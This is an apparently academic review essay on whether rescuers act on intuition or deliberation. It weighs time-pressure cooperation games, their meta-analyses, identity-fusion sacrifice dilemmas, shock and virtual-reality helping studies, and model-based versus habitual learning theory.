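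The better solution is to get nearly everyone to answer in time. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) let 935 people in Britain practise with the on-screen slider first, and told them they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the time rule. Compliance was high in both conditions, and hurried players contributed more. The researchers also tested whether time pressure had simply confused people, and concluded that confusion did not explain the result.

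This is the best single experiment in favour of the hypothesis. Isler and colleagues describe it as the first independent evidence from time pressure. They note that 12 of the 27 earlier time-limit studies came from groups with no ties to Rand's, and that none of those 12 found a positive effect. But it was one experiment with fewer than a thousand people, designed to detect an effect as large as the original.

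### Gifts to people who can't give anything back

In a public goods game, a player may contribute because she expects the others to. Someone drowning in a river has nothing to contribute, so rescuing him is closer to the dictator game, in which one person divides money between herself and someone who has no say. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 55 experiments on dictator games and charitable donations, with 10,898 people in total.

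Researchers encouraged intuition by hurrying people, giving them something to memorise while they decided, tiring them with a demanding task beforehand, or prompting them to trust their intuition. People encouraged to use intuition gave less in 58 percent of the experiments and more in 42 percent. The average effect was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.03. The effect was statistically significant in only 12 experiments, and in eight of those intuition made people more selfish.

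An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects in different people. Fromell and colleagues therefore looked for signs of inner conflict, whether intuition favoured sharing or selfishness. They reasoned that if intuition and deliberation conflict when people decide whether to share, the decision should use up willpower and make people worse at a demanding task afterwards. Some participants had to choose between their own gain and the other person's, while for others the same choice was best for both. The two groups then did about equally well on a test that requires people to suppress an automatic response.

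The second result is weaker evidence than the first because it depends on the assumption that willpower runs down with use. But together the two results give little reason to think that people deciding how to share money have to overcome a selfish or a generous impulse.

### Eighty-two experiments and Rand's reply

A larger meta-analysis, published in 2020, covered 82 experiments on cooperation games with 29,315 participants, all playing once for real money. It included everyone, whether or not they had obeyed the time rules. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points (p = 0.005), about a third of the main effect that Rand reported from 51 experiments in 2016.

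The results of individual experiments ranged from 9 points less cooperation to 32 points more, and chance did not explain about 62 percent of the variation. Most of this unexplained variation came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Their effect was about 15 points larger than that of time pressure. Without these six experiments, the overall effect fell to 1 point and was no longer significant (p = 0.076), and the share of variation not explained by chance fell to about 20 percent.

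One reason to leave out the six experiments is that people told to follow their emotions may take this as a hint to be kind, and so give more without deciding any more intuitively. Another is that the hypothesis doesn't explain why this method should work so much better than haste or distraction. On the other hand, an emergency usually arouses strong feelings, which a ten-second countdown may not do. If feelings make people generous, these six experiments may resemble rescue more closely than the other 76 do, although being told to use emotion is different from having an emergency arouse it.

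In 2019, Rand replied to an early version of this analysis with a meta-analysis of 91 experiments. The table compares the two results in percentage points of extra cooperation.

| | Critics' analysis | Rand's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 82 | 91 |
| All methods | 2.19 (p = 0.005) | 3.1 (p < 0.001) |
| Without emotion instructions | 1 (p = 0.076) | 1.6 (p = 0.009) |

Rand argued that the critics found no significant effect because they had left out games in which players move one after another. They replied that they had also run the analysis with such games, and that none of the versions without emotion instructions gave a significant effect. He also argued that many experiments had failed because players missed the time limit or misunderstood the game. The critics found that experiments with better compliance did not clearly show larger effects, and pointed out that the 21 laboratories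 had found no effect even among players who understood the game.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions. The largest estimate in the critics' alternative versions was 1.8 points, slightly more than Rand's 1.6. On a $4 stake, they disagree about whether intuition makes people give about 4 cents more or 6, and whether 4 cents is distinguishable from zero. An experiment would need more than 50,000 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference. Even if the effect exists, as Rand argues, it is much too small to explain most of what people give in these games.

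### Experiments since 2021

Later experiments suggest that the effect of haste depends on the situation. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, a 2021 paper on which Isler also worked, tested the social heuristics hypothesis against the opposite view, that people's first impulse is selfish and deliberation helps them resist it. In its second study, with about 1,600 participants, players contributed 62 percent of their money under a five-second limit and 65 percent after a delay (p = 0.043). Hurried players took about 5 seconds on average and delayed players about 28, so the time pressure worked as intended.

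Some of these players built up a shared fund, and others decided how much to leave in a fund that already existed. Under time pressure the first group was 7.2 points more cooperative than the second, but after a delay the gap was 1.3 points. Judging from these averages, time pressure barely changed how much people put into a new fund but made them take more out of an existing one. This is a problem for the idea of a general cooperative default, because putting money in and leaving it there help the group equally.

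The degree of time pressure may matter too. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* earlier found more selfish choices under extreme time pressure, and suggested that people need a moment to recognise that a strange situation resembles a familiar one before they can apply a familiar rule. On this view, light pressure makes people more cooperative and extreme pressure makes them less so. The passer-by who caught a boy falling from a sixth-floor window had almost no time to recognise anything, so a rule learned from ordinary favours would be unlikely to explain what he did.

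Two other experiments are more favourable to the hypothesis. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* (Costa, Arantes and Keating, 2022), 112 students played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Time pressure seemed to favour cooperation in the first 50 rounds. However, the hypothesis's distinctive prediction is about single games. When people play repeatedly, careful thought may also lead them to cooperate because it pays, and Rand's 2016 meta-analysis found no effect of intuition in repeated games.

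*Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* (2023) used the usual ten-second limit with people of different ages. An inborn tendency to cooperate should be fairly stable after childhood, while a learned one could change with experience, so the reported age differences fit a learned tendency better. However, people of different ages may also differ in how well they understand the game or how much they care about the money.

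The dispute has therefore narrowed since 2012. On average, haste increases cooperation in a single game by a few percentage points at most, and may have no effect. It is still unclear whether the effect is larger for particular people or situations, and the 2021 results suggest that haste reduces cooperation in some situations.

### From four dollars to a burning car

The money games are most informative about the proposal that rescuers extend a habit of doing small favours to emergencies, because sharing $4 is much more like a small favour than entering a burning car is. If that habit makes people only a cent or two per dollar more generous when they hurry, it is hard to believe that it also explains why they enter burning cars.

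A supporter of the explanation could say that the games are a poor test of rescue, because a page of instructions about payoffs puts people in a calculating mood and a cry for help does not. That may be true, but then the positive results of 2012 are not good evidence for the explanation either.

A small average effect could also hide a large effect in a few people. If one player in a hundred gave everything when hurried and nothing when given time to think, and the other 99 were unaffected, the average difference would be 1 percentage point. Carnegie medallists are far rarer than one in a hundred, so a strong impulse to help could be common among them and almost undetectable in an experiment with students. Showing this would require testing the same people more than once, or testing known rescuers under time pressure.

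The null results also don't suggest that rescuers deliberate. Players in these experiments usually read the rules before the clock started, so even those who were rushed could have already decided what to do. Someone who comes across a burning car has no such chance to prepare. The games involve no fear and no visible victim, and a player who keeps her $4 hurts nobody.

A player in a money game also has much less to learn by deliberating than a bystander in an emergency. She can only work out how her choice affects the payoffs, and she has only one way to help. A bystander who pauses beside a flooded river may realise that she could drown, but she may also notice a rope or see that the driver has already climbed out. Thinking could make her less willing to go into the water but more likely to save him.

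## Experiments with imagined sacrifice and mild danger

Researchers can't put volunteers in mortal danger, so their experiments on sacrifice imitate the danger or scale it down. Some describe a deadly situation and ask people what they would do. Others use a real but minor harm, usually a mild electric shock, and a few simulate an emergency in virtual reality. People who choose certain death in a written dilemma risk nothing, and a shock hurts but doesn't threaten anyone's life.

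### Dying for five compatriots

In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2014), Swann, Gómez and colleagues reported seven experiments in which Spanish students imagined dying to save their compatriots. The researchers expected the students' answers to depend on identity fusion, a felt oneness with a group or person. Strongly fused people feel tied to the individual members of a group, almost as if they were family, whereas someone can identify with a group without caring much about anyone in it. They measured fusion by asking students how much they agreed with seven statements such as "I am one with my country".

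They wrote two dilemmas. In the "summoning" dilemma, a runaway train is about to kill five Spaniards, and the student can flip a switch that diverts it onto the track where he or she is standing. In the "luring" dilemma, the train is heading for the student, who can survive by calling over five Spaniards who don't know that the train will kill them instead.

Swann and colleagues first asked 41 students which choice was more moral, and 37 (90 percent) said self-sacrifice was. When the researchers asked 622 other students what they would do, only 31 percent chose to die in the summoning dilemma and 50 percent in the luring dilemma. Strongly fused students were more likely to choose death in both. Students who chose to live rated their decision as less moral than students who chose to die rated theirs. Many of those who chose to live therefore seem to have known that they were falling short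 of their own standards.

Strongly fused students cared about staying alive about as much as other students did. In an experiment with 85 students, fusion had almost no correlation with the desire to survive (r = 0.02) but a moderate one with devotion to saving members of the group (r = 0.35). When the researchers ran a version in which the five people were foreigners, fusion with Spain made no difference to students' choices.

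### Thinking aloud

In their fourth experiment, Swann and colleagues recorded people's thoughts while they were still deciding, which avoids some of the problems with rescuers' later accounts. They gave the summoning dilemma to 293 students and asked 134 of them to think aloud. Judges listened to the 125 who spoke and rated how strongly each expressed five kinds of thought.

Among students who chose to die, the strongly fused mostly expressed distress about the five people and an immediate conviction that they should save them. The weakly fused gave the utilitarian reason that losing one life was better than losing five. Among students who chose to live, the weakly fused appealed to the survival instinct or said they didn't know the victims, while the strongly fused tended to reject the choice and insist that there must be a way to save everyone.

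These results suggest two ways of reaching the same decision, feeling for the victims and counting them. But only 22 percent of the students in this experiment chose to die. If the share was similar among those who thought aloud, the comparison between the two depends on fewer than 30 recordings. The judges' category for emotional engagement also combined distress with speed. The example they worked from included the words "I know without thinking that sacrificing myself is the right thing to do". So the ratings can't show whether strongly fused students decided faster or only with more feeling.

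The strongly fused students who refused to accept the choice and looked for a way to save all six people still wanted the five to live. Swann and colleagues describe this response as denial, which it is in a puzzle with only two answers. But a real emergency often has a third option, and the same response might lead a person to find it.

### Haste and the number of lives

The fifth experiment tested whether hurrying makes people more willing to die. Swann and colleagues gave 607 students the luring dilemma and told some of them to answer within ten seconds. They excluded 19 students who had not correctly identified the victims' nationality, 52 hurried students who answered too late, and 100 unhurried students who answered in under ten seconds, which left 436. In the seventh experiment, 1,368 students read a version of the luring dilemma in which they could call either one or five Spaniards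 to their deaths.

The table gives the percentage who chose to die. "Weakly" and "strongly" fused mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Weakly fused | Strongly fused |
|---|---|---|
| **Fifth experiment:** no time limit | 48.5 | 67.9 |
| **Fifth experiment:** ten seconds | 6.7 | 100 |
| **Seventh experiment:** one other life at stake | 32.1 | 79.7 |
| **Seventh experiment:** five other lives at stake | 57.0 | 76.1 |

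Haste had no significant effect overall, but it made strongly fused students more willing to die and weakly fused students less willing. In the money games, leaving out people who broke the time limits had produced a misleading result. Swann and colleagues used a similar rule, but both effects remained significant, though slightly weaker, when they included the students it had excluded.

The figures of 6.7 and 100 percent probably exaggerate the change. If we apply the researchers' reported regression effects to the unhurried percentages, we get about 18 percent for hurried students who were weakly fused and 85 percent for those who were strongly fused. These are still large shifts in opposite directions.

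A more serious limitation is that the luring dilemma does not involve rescue. Students who "sacrificed themselves" did nothing and let the train hit them, because the alternative was to trick five people into dying. The experiment therefore shows how haste affects people's willingness to kill others to save themselves, but haste may affect their willingness to step into danger differently.

Joo and Park (2017), in *Effect of identity fusion on decision to make extreme sacrifices*, used a scenario closer to rescue. Participants could save a romantic partner by dying in the partner's place, and some had only eight seconds to decide. Time pressure again increased self-sacrifice among highly fused people, but this time it made no difference among weakly fused people. Joo and Park also measured passionate love, concern for the partner's needs and how far people included the partner in their sense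 of self, but only fusion significantly predicted the choice to die.

The two experiments found similar results for people with a strong attachment but different results for people with a weak one. The simplest reading is that haste amplifies whatever attachment a person already has, which would explain why intuition can lead people towards danger or away from it. Swann and colleagues contrast two teachers who both seem to have reacted at once. When an earthquake struck his school in China in 2008, Fan Meizhong ran out without checking whether his pupils were following, and later explained that he had "a very strong sense of self-preservation". During the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, Liviu Librescu barricaded the classroom door with his body while his students escaped through a window, and the gunman killed him.

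Fusion is a less convincing explanation when the victim is a stranger. A soldier may be fused with his unit and a mother with her child, but many Carnegie medallists had never met the person they saved. These rescuers may feel something similar towards people in general, but fusion with a country did not make Swann's students more willing to die for foreigners.

The seventh experiment bears on whether these choices served a goal. Weakly fused students were much more willing to die for five people than for one, as expected if they were weighing the outcome. For strongly fused students, the number made no significant difference. Swann and colleagues infer that the strongly fused students followed a moral principle instead of calculating, but many parents would die for one child as readily as for two, and they would still want the child to live. The version with foreigners suggests that strongly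 fused students' choices did depend on who would benefit. None of the seven experiments included a dilemma in which the student's death saves nobody, which would be a closer equivalent of outcome devaluation.

### Sacrificing oneself or someone else

Most research on such dilemmas is about whether people may sacrifice someone else. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) compared this with sacrificing oneself. In the first experiment, 122 students in India and the United States rated their approval from 1 to 6. They approved about equally of diverting a train or similar threat toward themselves (3.87) and toward another person (3.98). When someone had to go into its path instead, they approved more of jumping (3.78) than of pushing someone else (3.31).

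A second experiment, mostly with students in Iran, tested whether people approve of sacrifice simply because the person making it suffers a great loss. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated self-sacrifice 0.82 on average, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. Sacrificing a relative also brings great loss, but participants rated it lowest. They seem to think that people may give up their own lives but not anyone else's, not even a close relative's.

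The ratings for self-sacrifice were only a little above the middle of the scale, which is much weaker support than the 90 percent in Swann's first experiment. One reason may be that Swann and colleagues made students choose the more moral of two options. Someone can think that dying for others is better than letting them die, but not think that anyone has to do it.

The choices people approve of also differ from those they say they would make. Sachdeva and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, in which people could divert a trolley towards another person, divert it towards themselves, or do nothing. Forty-eight percent chose to divert it towards the other person and 33 percent towards themselves.

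### Volunteers who like to think

All of these dilemmas are hypothetical, but Kinnunen and Windmann (2013), in *Dual-Processing Altruism*, asked 48 students in Frankfurt to make choices they believed were real. The students first filled in a questionnaire on how much they trusted their intuition and how much they enjoyed thinking ("need for cognition"). The researchers then told half of them to follow their gut feeling and half to deliberate, and had them play games for up to 80 euros.

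When the students thought the experiment was over, the experimenter gave them a flyer with a call for volunteers to lead discussions about tolerance with young people convicted of racist crimes. Kinnunen and Windmann had made this up to test moral courage, which they define as willingness to speak up or act when a situation conflicts with one's moral convictions. Forty-two percent of the students volunteered.

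Students who volunteered scored higher in need for cognition than those who declined (18.05 against 16.00, p = 0.035). Those who trusted their intuition more were more generous in the money games, but tended to be slightly less willing to volunteer. Telling students to follow their gut or to deliberate did not significantly affect their generosity or their willingness to volunteer. About 46 percent of those told to follow their gut volunteered, compared with 38 percent of those told to deliberate.

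This is evidence against the simple view that good deeds come from people who trust their instincts. Kinnunen and Windmann suggest that an intimidating request makes people want both to help and to withdraw, and that people who like to think may be better at overcoming the urge to withdraw. Similarly, a potential rescuer may need some self-control to act despite fear.

However, need for cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking, and a student who enjoys it may still have agreed to the request at once. The questionnaire measured it with only five items and was not very reliable, and the researchers warn against relying on the result until someone replicates it. They also point out that the order of the tasks may have mattered, because students who trusted their intuition had already given more away and may have felt they had done enough. Volunteers could also expect the unpleasant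 meeting to be some weeks away, so their decision was more like agreeing to a medical procedure than running into a fire.

### Electric shocks and the nearness of danger

None of the experiments so far exposed anyone to immediate harm. In *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* (2022), Vieira and colleagues used mild electric shocks to study how people's own fear affects whether they help. Forty-nine volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched what they took to be live video of another participant, who was working with the experimenters. A coloured circle showed whether he was about to get no shocks, one or two. He always got the shocks if the volunteer didn't help, but if the volunteer did, there was about a 70 percent chance that both of them would be shocked.

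Helping lowered the other man's risk of a shock from 100 percent to about 70 percent but raised the volunteer's from zero to about 70 percent. Someone who cared equally about both people and considered only the number of shocks would therefore have refused.

The researchers varied how near the threat was by changing when the volunteer had to answer. The circle stayed on the left of the screen for four seconds and then moved to the right for another four, and the shocks came at the end. In some trials, the volunteer had to answer near the beginning, and in others just before the shocks. Either way, the volunteer had less than two seconds to press a button.

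In an experiment with 98 people that Vieira and colleagues published in 2020, participants helped more often and answered faster when the shock was imminent. The 2022 experiment reproduced the faster answers but not the increase in helping (p = 0.22). Twenty-seven volunteers helped more often under imminent threat, 11 helped more often under distant threat, and 11 showed no difference. Vieira and colleagues note that the 2022 experiment was smaller, and that they had told volunteers to balance how often they helped and didn't help, which may have hidden an effect.

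Even a clear effect of nearness to danger would be hard to attribute to intuition. In the 2022 design, volunteers who answered just before the shock had already watched the circle for several seconds, so they could have decided before the question appeared, which would also make them answer faster. The experiment separates closeness to danger from time pressure, but the two occur together in most real rescues.

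The brain scans further supported the idea that self-defence can help people protect others. Vieira and colleagues looked at regions that respond when a person is in danger. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal grey were more active before decisions to help. Earlier research had linked these regions to quick reactions such as fight or flight, and had linked the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which were more active before other decisions, to slower, more flexible responses to danger.

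The researchers also compared patterns of brain activity with ratings that volunteers gave after the scan. The more closely activity in the left amygdala and left insula tracked how threatened volunteers had felt, the more often they helped. Helping was not related to how closely this activity tracked how distressed they thought the other man was. Volunteers who described themselves as more concerned for others helped slightly less often.

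If this is right, people may not need to suppress their fear to help, and the bodily reaction that prepares them to escape may also prepare them to protect someone else. *The convergence between defence and care in mammals* (2024) proposes that evolution adapted self-defence circuits to protect others. In a related experiment, Lojowska (2024) reported in *Threat-induced prosocial behavior* that possible harm to another person sharpened people's automatic attention in a way that helped them avoid causing that harm.

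But the scans are not strong evidence about what causes people to help. The differences between helping and not helping appeared only under distant threat, when volunteers answered early in the trial. The main analysis also counted button presses in safe trials as decisions not to help. A second analysis avoided this problem and confirmed the results for the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but it could include only 28 people. The insula and the anterior cingulate were also more active under distant than imminent threat, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

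Other research on urgency and fear is mixed. In *Are you more risk-seeking when helping others*, a study from 2023, higher personal risk made people less willing to help strangers, and this effect was stronger in more urgent situations. In *Acute anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by contrast, people who felt more acute anxiety reported more everyday altruism. That study can't show that anxiety made them more helpful, because people who cared more about others may also have had more to worry about.

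Even if rescuers rely on circuits for self-defence, their acts need not be reflexes. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, a 2026 experiment, concluded that people's responses depended on the perceived consequences as well as on how near the threat was.

### A fire in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers simulate a deadly emergency and observe how people act. In *Neuroanatomical basis of concern-based altruism in virtual environment*, Patil, Zanon and colleagues (2018) put 80 people in a simulated building with three other characters, which they believed other participants controlled. A fire broke out, and a voice told everyone to evacuate. Participants heard themselves coughing, their field of vision narrowed, and a bar showed their "life energy" running down.

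Near the exit, when the bar was almost empty, participants came across one of the other characters trapped under a heavy cabinet. Moving it took 150 button presses, and those who tried saw a flashing red light and heard a heartbeat speed up. The program secretly kept them from dying. According to NEWS.am's *Would you stop to help an injured stranger from a fire*, 65 percent stopped to help. Patil and colleagues counted everyone who stopped, including those who gave up before the victim was free.

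Those who stopped had scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others and had a larger right anterior insula. Vieira's experiment also linked the insula to helping, but its participants who reported more concern for others had helped less. Differences in what participants risked may explain part of this disagreement. Participants in the virtual fire risked only an imaginary life, so a little concern could be enough to make them stop at the cabinet. In the shock experiment, volunteers had to accept real pain repeatedly for a modest chance of sparing someone else.

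The virtual fire imitates a rescue better than a written dilemma does, because the victim appears without warning and helping takes effort. But the researchers told participants to behave as they would in real life and to get out as fast as possible. Some may have stopped because they thought the experiment was about the trapped man, although none said afterwards that they had suspected he was controlled by a computer. The main analysis also compared people who stopped with people who didn't, and did not examine how long they took to decide.

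It is still unclear how far people's answers to written dilemmas differ from what they would do. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a virtual trolley experiment in which 90 percent of participants diverted the trolley to kill one person instead of five, much as people say they would on paper. In several later experiments, participants chose to save the larger number more often in virtual reality than in writing. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, describes the first such study, which used a scenario with a gunman in an art gallery and found a similar difference, but only 36 people took part in the virtual version. All these experiments asked people to sacrifice someone else, so they provide little evidence about whether people who say they would die for others would really do it.

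People's stated willingness to die may not predict what they would actually do. In their sixth experiment, Swann and colleagues had some students think about themselves as Spaniards before reading the summoning dilemma, while others described the room they were in. Among weakly fused students, about 46 percent of the first group chose to die, compared with 10 percent of the second. If such a brief exercise can change the answer that much, the answer is probably a poor guide to what the same person would do in front of a train. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) found in six studies that fusion with a cause predicted stated willingness to fight and die for it better than moral conviction did. But one of the statements they used was "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control", and it is hard to imagine a situation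 in which anyone would have to act on that.

Attachment seems to affect what people actually do when helping requires little sacrifice. Swann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which strongly fused Spaniards gave more of their own money to compatriots in need. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes an experiment in which football fans saw a person who appeared injured in the street. They were more likely to help someone wearing their own club's shirt than someone wearing a rival's.

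## How a fast act can still serve a goal

None of the experiments on imagined sacrifice or mild danger tested whether people would still make the sacrifice if it no longer served its purpose. Psychologists who study learning have run this kind of test on rats since around 1980, using food as the goal. Their results help explain what would make a rescue a habit.

### Rats and spoiled food

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food seems to press in order to eat. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two rival explanations. Edward Tolman held that the rat has learned what pressing leads to, while Edward Thorndike held that food merely strengthens a link between the situation and the movement. Their predictions differ only when the rat stops wanting the food or the lever stops delivering it. The rat should then press less if Tolman was right and keep pressing if Thorndike was.

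In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and the others ill after they ate the free food. When all the rats were put back with the lever, which now delivered nothing, those that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than the others.

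Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them sick.

With enough practice, though, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review the evidence for this, and the exceptions to it, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Rats that can earn two foods by two different actions stay sensitive to the food's value even after long training. The last step before eating, when the rat puts its head into the food tray, apparently stays sensitive too, though the evidence for this is thinner. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum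 keeps heavily trained rats goal-directed, and damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even lightly trained rats act out of habit.

Researchers still use much the same test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavoured liquid food before they returned to the lever. Mice with limited training pressed less if the food was the flavour they had worked for than if it was a different one.

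### Looking ahead or using a stored value

Daw, Niv and Dayan turned the distinction into a computational theory. An animal or a machine can choose an action by working out where it leads, which computer scientists call model-based choice. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *T* is the probability that the action leads to a new situation *s*′, "max" takes the value of the best action *a*′ available there, and the sum runs over all the situations that might follow. At the end of the chain, the value is what the outcome is worth. For the rat, pressing leads to food in the tray, and the best action there is to eat, so pressing is worth as much as eating. If the food becomes worthless, pressing becomes worthless too once the rat recalculates its value.

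Model-free choice skips this work. The animal stores a single number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after each experience:

new value = old value + *α* × (result − old value)

The learning rate, *α*, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one experience changes the stored number. That number records only how good the result was, not what it was. A rat that relies on it will therefore keep pressing for spoiled food until new experience lowers the number.

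Looking ahead is more flexible but, as Kool (2018) notes, always takes more time and effort than looking up a stored value. Daw and colleagues add that errors build up with every step a person foresees, while stored values need a lot of experience to become accurate. They propose that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time. In their simulations, looking ahead gave the less uncertain estimate early in training. Stored values later became less uncertain for the lever, two steps from the food, but not for the tray, one step away.

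They also hold that habit and planning pursue the same ends, and that in familiar conditions the stored value may serve those ends better. They reject the idea that habit is an irrational impulse interfering with a rational planner.

The theory gives conflicting predictions about rescue. Hardly anyone has enough experience of burning cars to have learned a reliable value for running towards one, which favours looking ahead. But rescuers have very little time, and Daw and colleagues expect heavy mental demands to discourage looking ahead. They mention that computer scientists often compromise by looking a step or two ahead and using stored values for the rest. A rescuer might picture getting the car door open and rely on a lifelong sense that it is good to get people out of danger. The decision could be very quick and still depend on someone being in the car.

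### A burning car

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A woman sees a burning car and hears the driver crying for help. If she runs over, she has a 0.6 chance of saving a life, which she values at 10, and a 0.1 chance of dying, which she counts as a loss of 20. Staying where she is counts as zero. If she looks ahead, running is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +4

She also has a stored value of +5 for running to a cry for help, because doing so has usually turned out well. Both numbers are positive, so she runs no matter which one she uses, and an onlooker would see no difference. In the table, the situation changes but the cry for help stays the same.

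| Situation | Chance of saving the driver | Chance that she dies | Value from looking ahead | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver trapped | 0.6 | 0.1 | +4 | +5 |
| Driver already out but still crying for help | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | +5 |
| Driver trapped and the fire has spread | 0.1 | 0.3 | −5 | +5 |
| Driver trapped, and she fetches an extinguisher first | 0.7 | 0.05 | +6 | none |

A rescuer who looks ahead stays back once the driver is out or the fire has spread, and fetches the extinguisher if she notices it. If she relies on the stored value instead, she runs straight to the car in all of these cases.

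She could hardly unlearn the habit by experience. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and she runs to an empty car and comes back unhurt. The result is 0, so the stored value falls from 5 to 4.5. Further pointless runs would bring it closer to zero but never below, because she can learn only from the runs she survives. This is a general problem for the idea that people carry over a habit of helping from daily life. They learned the habit from small favours that didn't kill them, so the stored value doesn't include the harm of dying.

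A real case like this could easily mislead us. If the driver stopped shouting once he was out, a woman acting out of habit would stop too, because her cue would be gone. A fair test has to make the rescue pointless while the cue remains.

An action that immediately follows a cue isn't necessarily a habit. *Environmental control of social goals* (2023) describes research in which a cue prompts an action by bringing a desired outcome to mind. A cry for help may work this way if it makes the woman think of someone burning and she runs to prevent it.

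### Inborn responses and moral judgment

*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) applies the same framework to helping and includes a third system, named after Ivan Pavlov. This system produces responses that are neither planned nor learned from their results. They are inborn reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain, and signals that predict food or pain can also trigger them.

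Pavlovian reactions can be extremely rigid. In one procedure, animals learn that a signal means food and begin to approach it. The experimenter then changes the rule so that food arrives only if they stay away. The animals keep approaching for thousands of trials and lose the food each time. Yet these reactions, unlike habits, change with the animal's needs. Rats normally avoid a lever that signals very salty water, but they sniff and nibble it after a drug mimics a salt deficiency.

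If people have an inborn pull towards a screaming child, researchers using outcome devaluation could mistake it for a goal. A rescuer might lose the urge to go as soon as she no longer felt distressed for the child, and so appear to be acting for the child's safety. A better test would be a situation in which going to the child makes things worse. For example, a father who can't swim might see his child drowning and have a rope at his feet. If the pull is Pavlovian, he may jump in instead of throwing the rope.

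In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each applied this framework to moral judgment to explain why many people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. Cushman argued that pushing people has a negative stored value because it has usually led to harm and punishment, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. He cited an experiment in which people pretended to hurt someone, for example by hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew that nobody would feel anything. Their aversion persisted without the harm, much as the heavily trained rat keeps pressing for spoiled food. Crockett gave inborn reactions a larger role, and suggested that an aversion to harm can stop people from thinking through any plan that begins with harm.

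Both theories were mainly about reluctance to do harm. For helping, the equivalent would be a positive value stored for an act, such as running to a cry, because it has brought thanks and returned favours in the past. David Rand's explanation of rescue is close to this. Intuition in the Bear and Rand model also works like a stored value, because it produces the same response whether or not helping benefits the helper. Nobody seems to have run a version of the fake-leg experiment for helping, in which people act out a rescue that they know can't help anyone.

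Gęsiarz and Crockett warn against matching these systems to fast and slow thinking, partly because doing so blurs the difference between learned and inborn responses. But they describe the goal-directed system as deliberate and rather slow. The slowness surprises them, since the brain can do many things at once, and they accept it largely because a demanding memory task makes people worse at looking ahead. This finding is a reason to doubt that a rescuer can plan several steps in a second, but a weaker reason to doubt that she can foresee a single step.

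### The trouble with giving people habits

Habits are surprisingly hard to create in people in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) knew of only one experiment, from 2009, in which longer training had made people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. Their own five attempts to produce this effect all failed.

In their first experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then unplugged the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. In their last experiment, 51 people in Amsterdam pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn. Some trained for one day and pressed about 2,100 times on average, while others trained for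 three days and pressed about 11,400 times. They then ate one of the two snacks until they wanted no more. When they returned to the keys, both groups pressed less for that snack, by a similar amount.

The Amsterdam experiment ended with a speed test in which pictures representing the two snacks appeared for 0.8 seconds each. Participants were to respond only for the snack they still wanted. Each picture appeared 27 times, and on average participants pressed 22.5 times for the wanted snack and 2.6 times for the other. So people can act very quickly and still act for what they want. However, these participants had chosen the snack before the test began, and they may have looked ahead once, at leisure, and then followed a simple rule of pressing for one picture and ignoring the other.

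People also use such rules outside the laboratory. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes research on if-then plans of the form "if I see X, I will do Y". In one experiment, these plans reduced responses for unwanted outcomes more than a general resolution about the outcome did. A first-aider who has decided in advance what to do when someone collapses can respond at once, and the response will serve the purpose she had when she made the plan. She may not abandon it as quickly if it stops serving that purpose.

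De Wit and colleagues also asked the Amsterdam participants how automatic their pressing had felt. People who had trained for three days agreed more strongly than those who had trained for one day that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to" (p = 0.004), and perhaps that they had "pressed without thinking" (p = 0.079), although the overall difference in automaticity could be due to chance. Yet they were no less sensitive to the value of the snacks. People can apparently feel that they are acting without thinking while still responding to the action's outcome, which is another reason not to take a medallist's "I didn't think" as evidence of habit.

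None of this shows that people lack strong habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that longer training might have worked, and that healthy people may form habits in the laboratory but override them. People also practice everyday habits for years. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* tested a habit its participants already had, going on green and stopping on red, and found that it was hard to override when the rule changed.

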